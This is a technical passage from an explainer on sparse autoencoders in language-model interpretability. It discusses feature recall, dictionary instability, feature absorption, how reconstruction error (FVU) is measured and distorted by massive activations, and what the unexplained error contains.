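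A sparse dictionary can't separate some features, however long it trains. Suppose that duck and pond always appear together at equal strength. Every activation then contains some multiple of v_duck + v_pond, and one latent in that direction reconstructs their contribution perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. More data would help only if it included examples where one feature appears without the other.

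### Latents that are silent when their concept is present

A dictionary can have a correctly labeled latent for a concept and still miss most occurrences of that concept. Anthropic distinguishes a latent's specificity, how likely the concept is to be present when the latent is active, from its sensitivity, how likely the latent is to be active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to check because a researcher can read the texts that activate the latent. Checking sensitivity requires finding texts about the concept without using the latent.

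In July 2024, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts. The researchers kept passages rated at least 9 out of 10 and checked whether the latent that Anthropic had presented as an example of the concept responded to any token in each passage. There were too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not respond to most of the relevant passages. For instance, the brain science latent did not respond to a passage about what stops axons from growing back in the central nervous system.

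Other latents filled some of the gaps. One that responded to the history of tourist attractions was active in every passage with a high rating for that topic. For brain science, the most sensitive latent seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and another responded near the word "brain". Several narrow latents may together cover a broad concept, much as several latents can cover the knight on f3. But the researchers could not account for all the clear examples this way, and they suggested that in the worst case the remaining gap might be due to dark matter.

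This result also affects the frequency rule. Anthropic searched for missing concepts by checking whether some latent specifically represented each one, but a latent can pass that test and still not activate on most texts about the concept. The share of concepts with a latent therefore probably overstates how much of each concept the dictionary captures.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

If an SAE finds a fixed set of features in a network, retraining it from a different random start should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on several models. They paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner,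 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with 33,000 latents shared 42%. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

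Ecologists use a similar kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals, and m animals appear in both, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

As an illustration, if we treat each Llama dictionary as a sample of 131,000 features, 30% of which appear in both, the formula gives an estimated total of 131,000 / 0.3, or about 437,000 features. The two runs together would have found about 223,000 of these and missed about 214,000.

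Paulo and Belrose's data contradict the formula's assumption that every feature is equally easy to find. They trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. If each feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any run, about 1.3% (0.58⁸) of one run's latents would be missing from all eight others, but the actual figure was about 35%.

The estimate can be far too low when some features are much harder to find than others. Suppose every run finds the same 40,000 common features and an independent random 1% of 9.1 million rare ones. Each dictionary then has 131,000 latents, and about 31% of them recur in a second run. The formula gives about 420,000 features, but the true number is 9.14 million.

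A network with far fewer features could produce the same overlap. If it has only 40,000, and each SAE finds them all and fills its remaining 91,000 latents with arbitrary directions, about 30% of the latents will again recur. The estimate of 437,000 would be more than ten times too high. We therefore can't tell from overlap alone whether a network has 40,000 features or 9 million.

The matching rule also affects the result. Delisle and Tan, who compared only decoder directions and did not require one-to-one pairs, found that 44–68% of latents recurred across the models they tested. They trace part of the instability to massive activations, a few unusually large values that each run reconstructs from different latents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which the subspaces spanned by the latents largely recurred, even though individual latents often did not. Two runs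 might therefore capture much the same information but divide it differently among their latents.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE's size also affects how it divides up a concept. Anthropic's smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific than the original. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also find new concepts. The two larger SAEs had latents related to earthquakes that had no counterpart near the San Francisco latent in the smallest. A count of new latents therefore includes both split features and new concepts, along with latents that cover different stretches of a single curved feature, as with Claude's character counts.

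Because of splitting, whether a feature counts as missing depends on which SAEs are compared. The smallest SAE seems to have found San Francisco when examined alone, but someone who had seen the largest might say that the smallest found a vague summary and missed eleven features. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, broke latents into further components, so even a specific latent may not be a basic unit.

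A related problem, feature absorption, makes general latents unreliable. Suppose that a network has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", along perpendicular unit vectors. On "lion", both are active at strength 1:

x = v_L + v_lion

An SAE can represent this with two latents, each active at strength 1. Or its "lion" latent can point along (v_L + v_lion)/√2 and be active at strength √2, while the "starts with L" latent stays at zero. Both reconstruct x exactly. The second has a lower penalty under both common sparsity measures, the number of active latents (one instead of two) and the sum of their activations (1.41 instead of 2).

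The "starts with L" latent then responds to words starting with L except those with latents of their own. Someone checking the texts that activate it would see only correct examples. Absorption might explain some of the silent latents in Anthropic's sensitivity test, though the researchers did not test for it. A larger dictionary can also make an existing latent less sensitive, because it has room for more latents for specific words. He and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption could explain why their attention-output SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than those with 16,000.

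Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs don't uncover a universal set of features. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing activation space into categories, each of which can be divided further. If so, there may be no fixed number of features for a dictionary to miss, because the count depends on how finely the space is divided.

However, a network could have a definite list of features even if dictionaries disagree about it. Synthetic data has such a list, and SAEs still fail to recover it correctly. In the experiments with 256 known features, 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents split at least one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take results like these as evidence of a weakness in SAEs and their training. We think their benchmark shows that this weakness could explain the disagreement, but it can't show that language models also have a definite list, because the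 benchmark's designers built one into its data.

Researchers can still measure recall on a list of concepts if they fix the list and the matching rule in advance, as Anthropic did with London's boroughs. To extend the result to everything the model represents, they would have to choose how finely to divide the rest into concepts.

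## How is the unexplained share of an activation measured?

Unlike a count of missing features, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) requires only a dictionary and some text. As a formula, it is

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over tokens. Many papers report the explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU. An SAE that rebuilds every activation perfectly has an FVU of 0. One that outputs the average activation for every token has an FVU of 1, and a worse one can exceed 1.

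For example, the four activations (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1) and (9, −1) have an average of (10, 0). Each has a squared distance of 2 from that average, so the denominator of the FVU is 2. If an SAE reconstructs the first number exactly but halves the second, the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 for every activation, and the FVU is 0.25/2 = 12.5%.

Without subtracting x̄, the denominator would be the average squared length, 102, and the same reconstruction would seem to leave only 0.25% unexplained. He and colleagues subtract the dataset's average.

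If the first number is spread out, so that the activations are (20, 1), (20, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the SAE still gets the first number right and halves the second. The denominator rises to 101 and the FVU falls to 0.25%, although the SAE reconstructs the second number as badly as before.

### One direction with most of the variance

In trained transformers, early layers write very large values into a few entries of the residual stream at certain tokens, often including the first token of a text. These massive activations draw attention to those tokens, largely regardless of what the text is about. As a result, the activations vary far more along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), than along any other. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

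Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Since the error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest of the error, the FVU splits exactly into

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_outside

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so that error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

FVU_outside ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

The dominance factor is 1/(1 − w₁). For GPT-2, w₁ is about 0.97 and the total FVU is about 0.4%, which gives 0.4% / 0.03, or about 13%. Unrounded inputs give 14.1%, which matches the measured value. For Qwen-2.5-7B the dominance factor is about 890, so its SAE can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance not counted in w₁.

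Delisle and Tan trained these SAEs on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with 64 active latents per token and four times as many latents as dimensions. The last column of the table gives results for SAEs trained on activations with PC1 removed.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | FVU outside PC1, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
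| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen dictionary has the lowest total FVU of the five, and the Gemma dictionary has the highest. Outside PC1, the Qwen dictionary has the highest FVU and the Gemma dictionary has the second lowest.

These dictionaries capture a lot of structure outside PC1. In GPT-2, the SAE leaves 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, while reconstructing activations from the next 64 principal components, the same ones for every token, leaves 54% unexplained.

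The problem also affects image models. On the vision transformer DINOv2, an SAE had an FVU of 1.3% in total and 34% outside PC1. On a version of DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens, which largely prevent massive activations, the FVU was 43% in total and 44% outside PC1. Comparing only the totals would make the second model seem 33 times harder to explain.

### Choices that change the number

Because massive activations occur on few tokens, the FVU depends on which tokens researchers include. Leaving out the first position lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, because other tokens have massive activations too.

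Passage length matters for the same reason. Delisle and Tan tested one published dictionary for Pythia-160M on passages of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Its total FVU rose from 2.4% to 6.3% and then 11.9%, while its FVU outside PC1 fell from 19.4% to 17.8%. Longer passages seem to dilute the massive activations, which shrinks the denominator.

PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. A rise in total FVU from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a smaller PC1 share rather than a worse dictionary.

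Normalizing activations by dividing them all by the same number doesn't change the FVU, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. Rescaling each token's activation to the same length can change it, because massive activations no longer dominate. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 work on activations rescaled this way. When Delisle and Tan measured one of these dictionaries on the rescaled activations, its FVU outside PC1 was 1.03 times its total FVU. When they converted the reconstructions back to the original scale, it was 10.9 times the total.

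Another option is to discard extreme tokens. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained without them. If the evaluation includes those tokens, one of the layer 7 dictionaries has a total FVU of 102%, slightly worse than always guessing the average. Discarding 0.8% of the tokens reduces this to 24%. At layer 18, discarding about the same share raises the total from 23% to 33%, because these tokens account for a larger share of the variance than of the error.

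More latents usually lower the FVU. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, doubling the number of active latents from 64 to 128 lowered the total FVU from 0.68% to 0.51%, and halving it to 32 raised the total to 0.83%. Doubling the dictionary size instead lowered the total to 0.59%. But He et al. found that raising the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance of their Qwen3 dictionaries.

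### Typical values for open dictionaries

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced one of the largest open collections of dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest dictionaries have about a million latents. During training, the researchers divided the activations at each site by a fixed number, so massive activations kept their relative size.

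Delisle and Tan measured 12 of these dictionaries, all for the 1-billion-parameter model, and 32 from Gemma Scope (the earlier collection for Gemma 2), Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-2 release. Total FVU ranged from 5% to 42%, and FVU outside PC1 ranged from 11% to 44%. The table gives some examples.

| Dictionary | Model and layer | Latents | Active per token | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
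|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 22 | 65,536 | 62 | 17.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 110 | 14.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 131,072 | 32 | 14.6% | 15.1% |

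Gemma Scope 2 has a better total at layer 13 than at layer 22, but does slightly worse there outside PC1. The table is not a ranking of the collections, because the dictionaries differ in size and sparsity, the OpenAI figures are for rescaled activations, and Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens may differ from the text each dictionary was trained on. The dominance factor is much smaller here than in Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for GPT-2 and Qwen, partly because the Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope figures leave out special tokens such as the start-of-text token.

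### Removing the direction before training

Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any perpendicular unit vector. A single latent along v could rebuild the component a·v, but so could two latents pointing along

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

each with strength a/(2 cos θ). Their sideways parts cancel, so the sum is exactly a·v. This works for any u and for any θ between 0 and 90°, so the number of perfect solutions is infinite. The FVU is the same for all of them, which explains why training runs differ in the latents they use for PC1.

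The choice matters to anyone who ranks latents by how much damage removing each one causes. If cos θ = 0.25, removing one of the two latents leaves a squared error of 4a², while removing both leaves a². Latents like these can rank highly because something else was cancelling them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

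To fix this, Delisle and Tan compute v from the training activations and subtract the average and the PC1 component from each activation. They train the SAE on what remains, then add both back to its output, because the model depends on them. In the seven models where the top-ranked latents had been less reproducible than the rest, the share of the top 50 that recurred in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Running the model on the reconstructions also did up to 44% less damage to its predictions.

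The improvement in reconstruction was smaller in most models. The FVU outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by 1–5% in the others. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1, so removing PC1 freed these latents for other features. The new SAEs use one extra number, the PC1 coefficient. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing only 63 active latents, the Qwen SAEs kept almost all of their gain and SAEs for three other models kept 68–80%.

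Two easier fixes make the top-ranked latents reproducible without improving reconstruction much. The first leaves latents partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking and requires no retraining. The second penalizes the strengths of the latents, since two latents at an angle need larger strengths than one along v. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6% to 95%, while the FVU outside PC1 stayed at about 13.9%.

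Another alternative is whitening, which rescales the activations to make their variance more even across directions. In Qwen, whitening reduced the FVU outside PC1 by 39% but multiplied the total FVU by 2.4, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which version of the FVU one uses.

With PC1 removed, 11–28% of the remaining variance was still unexplained in the nine models for which Delisle and Tan give figures. Removing PC1 therefore makes this kind of dark matter easier to see but eliminates only a small part of it in most models.

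### What a random network scores

An FVU of 15% is hard to interpret without knowing what FVU an SAE would reach if there were nothing interesting to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies of them with random weights. In some copies, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Other copies kept the trained token embeddings, or were the models as they were before training.

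In many settings, SAEs for the random copies had reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. Their latents also seemed about as interpretable. A language model tested this by writing a description of each latent from texts that activated it, then using the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the latent. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models.

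An SAE can do well on a random network because text is itself sparse, with each word appearing in only a few places. If the input is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse sum with different directions. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice. Reconstruction was often much worse, and interpretability fell almost to chance.

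Each latent in the random copies tended to respond to just one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores don't show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Scores based on known properties can show it, as they did for Karvonen and colleagues' board-game models.

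Massive activations make reconstruction scores harder to compare. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) holds about 4–5% of the variance throughout an untrained Pythia-160M, but more than 90% in the middle layers of the trained one. If the same was true in Heap and colleagues' experiments, the trained model would have a larger error outside PC1 than an untrained model with the same total score.

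Researchers can also test SAEs whose dictionaries are partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report that these constrained SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones. The constraint still leaves room to learn, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be perpendicular to its starting point. But if an SAE can explain 79% of the variance with directions this close to random, explaining 85% is weak evidence that it has found the directions the network uses.

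Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%. SAEs with similar FVU can therefore miss very different numbers of features. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

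### Small signals that decide the answer

Variance measures how far activations spread out, not how much information they give the model. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, removing the first principal component (PC1) changed the accuracy of probes for sentiment, news topic and emotion by less than 0.2 percentage points, even where PC1 held over 95% of the variance. The models do need PC1, since setting it to its overall average made their predictions worse, drastically so for Qwen. But in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, setting it to the average for each token position did almost no harm. In GPT-2, then, PC1 holds about 97% of the variance but gives the model almost no information beyond the token's position.

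Relations can instead account for little variance but have a large effect on the answer, as with the binding IDs that link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand. In an invented example, the variance outside PC1 is 100 and the IDs for the first and second person are 2 apart. An SAE learns a latent for "name of a resident" that reconstructs both IDs as their midpoint, and it does the same for the countries. Each ID is then off by 1, giving a squared error of 1. Even if every token carried an ID like this, the FVU outside PC1 would be only 1%. If PC1 held 97% of the variance, the total FVU would be 0.03%.

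The reconstruction would nevertheless have lost the whole relation, leaving the model to guess, as in Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's midpoint edits.

Moving the IDs closer together lowers the FVU, but losing them is just as serious. If they are 1 apart instead of 2, replacing them with their midpoint leaves a squared error of 0.25, and the FVU outside PC1 falls to 0.25%. A later layer's ability to tell the original IDs apart depends on the noise along the direction that separates them, not on the total variance. If that noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold halfway between the IDs makes fewer than one mistake in a million. The FVU is also an average over tokens, so if only one token in 1,000 carries an ID, losing the IDs adds 1,000 times less to the FVU.

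A dictionary with a low FVU can therefore still be missing much of the relational information, and one with a high FVU may have kept the binding IDs and lost something else. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the variance binding IDs hold in a real model.

Training has the same bias as the metric, because the squared error that an SAE minimizes is the numerator of the FVU. In the example with IDs 2 apart, a latent that distinguishes Alice's ID from Bob's would reduce the squared error by 1 whenever it was active. If the training loss includes a penalty of more than 1 for each active latent, the loss is lower without that latent. If the SAE instead keeps only the 64 most active latents, the ID's latent may be left out in favor of latents for features that make up far more of the activation.

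The closest evidence from real dictionaries comes from Delisle and Tan's attempts to change a model's answer by editing up to five latents. One task was to choose between "is" and "are", which depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The other used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply the name that appears only once. With Gemma-2-2B, the edits succeeded 77% of the time on the first task but only 3% on the second, although the same dictionary explained 95% of the total variance. This is consistent with relations being harder to find in a dictionary, but the evidence is weak because Delisle and Tan chose the latents from the 50 that mattered most on ordinary text, which may not have included any for the names in the test.

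## What does the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder contain?

If every activation were a sparse sum of feature directions, a large enough dictionary could in principle learn them all, and the reconstruction error would shrink towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that it seems to level off instead. They trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-2 small, on GPT-4 and on smaller models from GPT-4's family. Each SAE keeps only the k largest latents on each token. They measured the FVU on activations rescaled to the same length, and a power law fitted their results much better when they added a constant. For GPT-4, an SAE with n latents has

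FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term depends on n. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to

FVU ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

With 16 million latents, the reconstruction error is about 30%. About 10% comes from the term that shrinks as latents are added, and the other 20% does not depend on the number of latents. Halving the first part would take about 70 times as many latents. Raising k to 128 lowers the second part only to 18%.

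The constant surprised Gao and colleagues because an SAE with enough latents can reconstruct any activation. It could have a latent for every possible direction and use one at a time, though such a dictionary would explain nothing. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured components take far more latents to reconstruct.

### Splitting the error with a regression

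Engels and colleagues tried to explain this constant in their paper on dark matter by measuring how much of an SAE's error a linear function of the activation can predict. They tested 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit each regression and the rest to test it.

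One regression predicts the squared length of the error with a single vector a, and another predicts the whole error vector with a matrix B. Leaving out constant terms, these are

‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a·x

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

The regression for the squared length had an R² of 70–95%, depending on the SAE. The regression for the error vector had an R² of 15–72%. Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx, the linear error, and the remainder, x − x̂ − Bx, the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the variance that is still unexplained after adding Bx to the SAE's reconstruction:

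FVU_nonlinear = E‖x − x̂ − Bx‖² / E‖x − x̄‖² ≈ (1 − R²) · FVU

Suppose a small SAE has an FVU of 30% and two-thirds of its error is predictable. Its nonlinear FVU is then 10%. A larger SAE with an FVU of 20%, half of whose error is predictable, also has a nonlinear FVU of 10%.

The real dictionaries followed this pattern in two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, and a smaller share of each error was linear. The nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant among SAEs with the same number of active latents, and fell when more latents could be active. In the other layers examined this way, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. On individual tokens from layer 20, the linear error also shrank with dictionary size, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller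 ones.

Engels and colleagues then extrapolated both trends to larger dictionaries, using SAEs with about 60 active latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the total FVU and a horizontal line to the nonlinear FVU. The curve for total FVU levels off above the horizontal line. This suggests that the error contains a part that disappears as the dictionary grows, which they attribute to absent features, as well as a linear part and a nonlinear part that never disappear.

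### Why the length of the error is predictable

It seems odd that a linear function can predict a squared length. Engels and colleagues explain it with features that are either on or off. Suppose that the error e is a sum of missing features along perpendicular unit vectors vᵢ, and that the strength wᵢ of each is always either 0 or some fixed value sᵢ. Either way, wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ, so

‖e‖² = Σ wᵢ² = Σ sᵢwᵢ

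If a = Σ sᵢvᵢ, the inner product a·e equals Σ sᵢwᵢ, which is the squared length of e, so the prediction is exact. For example, if the missing features are a duck of strength 2 and a pond of strength 3, the probe gives 4 for the duck alone, 9 for the pond alone and 13 for both, which are the correct squared lengths. The probe has to read x rather than e, but a·x equals a·e if the features the SAE has learned are perpendicular to the missing ones.

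The prediction is approximate when directions are only nearly perpendicular, and it works best if few features are active together. It is also less accurate when strengths vary. Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the prediction and the true squared length when each strength follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1, but their formula gives 6/√44, or about 0.90, which is an R² of 82%. Features whose strengths vary a lot could therefore still produce the values Engels and colleagues observed.

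If a noise vector g is as likely as −g, no linear function of g can predict its squared length, because the two vectors have the same squared length but opposite inner products with any probe. Regressing a vector's squared length on the vector can therefore test for features. The nonlinear error scored notably lower on this test than the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

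The squared length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, and Engels and colleagues consider this good news for the linear representation hypothesis. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because a large average activation would have the same effect. Writing x = x̄ + g gives

‖x‖² = ‖x̄‖² + 2x̄·g + ‖g‖²

The middle term is linear in g. If x̄ is long compared with g, this term accounts for most of the variation in length, whatever g is made of.

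### Is the linear part made of missing features?

To interpret the two parts, Engels and colleagues assume that an SAE's error has three sources: features the SAE has not learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and errors the SAE introduces when it reconstructs the features it has learned. A linear map can pick out the missing features and the dense component if they occupy a subspace of their own. It should do badly on the introduced errors because the SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation.

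They tested this on artificial activations whose features they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations and hid some of the latents to imitate missing features. They also added random noise, either before the reconstruction to imitate the dense component or after it to imitate introduced error. The method's estimates had a correlation with the added noise of 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error.

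The method failed when Engels and colleagues built activations from random directions. Each activation was a sum of about 100 of 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. They hid some of the directions and added no noise, so missing features were the only source of error. The nonlinear FVU should have been zero, but it was positive, and largest when they hid an intermediate number of directions. They suspect that random directions imitate language model features poorly. That is plausible, but the failure also shows that features an SAE has not learned can look like nonlinear error.

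A much smaller example from Shi and colleagues, in which two rare features share one dimension, shows why. Suppose a duck sets the activation to +1, a frog sets it to −1, and the two are equally common. An SAE with a single latent for the duck reconstructs every positive value and outputs zero for the rest. Its error consists almost entirely of the missing frog, but the best linear prediction of that error captures only half its variance. The other half therefore counts as nonlinear, although adding one latent for the frog would remove all of it.

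The error can also be linear when no feature is missing. In the earlier example of an SAE that halves the second number of every activation, the error is exactly half of that number, which is a linear function of the activation. Since the Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, Engels and colleagues checked whether the linear error was just a correction for this shrinkage. If it were, Bx would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

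There is a deeper difficulty with the word "nonlinear". Any activation is a linear function of itself, so the regression can fail on x − x̂ only because of x̂. If Cx is the best linear prediction of the SAE's reconstruction, then B is the identity matrix minus C, and

x − x̂ − Bx = Cx − x̂

The nonlinear error is therefore how far the SAE's output departs from a linear function of its input. A method that kept only the 60 largest principal components would have a nonlinear FVU of zero, however much it left out. The nonlinear FVU doesn't directly measure whether the network stores anything nonlinearly, such as the onion codes in small recurrent networks.

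The two parts differ slightly in other ways. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents whose error was half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the linear error. The latents trained on the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test like the one Heap and colleagues used. These results fit the idea that missing features are mostly in the linear part. But both SAEs left more than half the variance unexplained, and trained and random networks can score similarly on such tests.

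Better evidence comes from giving an SAE fewer features to learn. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B from about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, which Google DeepMind had trained on general text. If the linear error consists of missing features, an SAE that can use all its latents for medicine should have less of it on medical text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and their remaining error was smaller and less linear.

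The comparison doesn't prove that every latent gained represents a medical feature. O'Neill and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice exam questions and put their texts into a uniform format, so an SAE trained on them can also do without some latents that general text would require. Still, the linear error shrank when they narrowed the range of texts, which is hard to explain if that error was mostly noise.

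### How much of the error comes from the encoder?

An SAE can have the right dictionary and still activate the wrong latents. In the example with three directions in a plane, a simple readout missed the capybara, but a better method could have found it.

Inference-time optimization keeps the dictionary fixed but replaces the encoder with a search for a good combination of latents for each activation. Engels and colleagues used an algorithm called gradient pursuit. At each step, it adds the latent whose direction best matches the part of the activation that is still unexplained, then adjusts the strengths of all the latents chosen so far. They stopped the algorithm when it had used as many latents as the original encoder.

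On the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using gradient pursuit instead of the encoder to choose latents reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrects easy linear mistakes such as shrinkage. If so, most of the nonlinear error doesn't come from the encoder's choice of latents. But the encoder may cause more of the error than this reduction shows, because gradient pursuit never replaces a latent it has chosen and so may miss the best combination.

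The gain can be much larger for other dictionaries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs designed to need fewer parameters, with 4,096 latents for activations of 512 numbers. At every setting tested, a similar algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, reduced the length of their error by 15–25% compared with the trained encoder, or roughly 28–44% in squared error. The encoder's share of the error therefore has to be measured for each kind of SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also showed, using synthetic data, that a lower error doesn't guarantee better latents.

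Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the nonlinear error from earlier parts of the model. In Gemma 2, the residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the stream before it and the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. The researchers used the SAE reconstruction of each of these three components to predict the error of the SAE for the sum. Each reconstruction predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. SAEs elsewhere in the model therefore capture some of what the later SAE fails to reconstruct, but not most of it.

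The later SAE's reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this partly follows from how the nonlinear error is defined. It is Cx − x̂, so the reconstruction x̂ always contains it with the sign reversed.

### Signals that are present on most tokens

A sparsity penalty assumes that any one token needs only a few latents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show what happens to a signal that breaks this assumption, even if the SAE has a perfect dictionary. In their model, an activation is

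h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a single direction, such as one for the word "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. All k directions are perpendicular and the dictionary contains every one of them. The code z minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths.

With perpendicular directions, the best code moves each strength towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. Each of the k − 1 random strengths has a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1), which gets smaller as k grows, while the threshold stays where it is. Writing u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b) for the threshold measured in standard deviations, Ma and colleagues prove that

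E‖z₂…ₖ‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u

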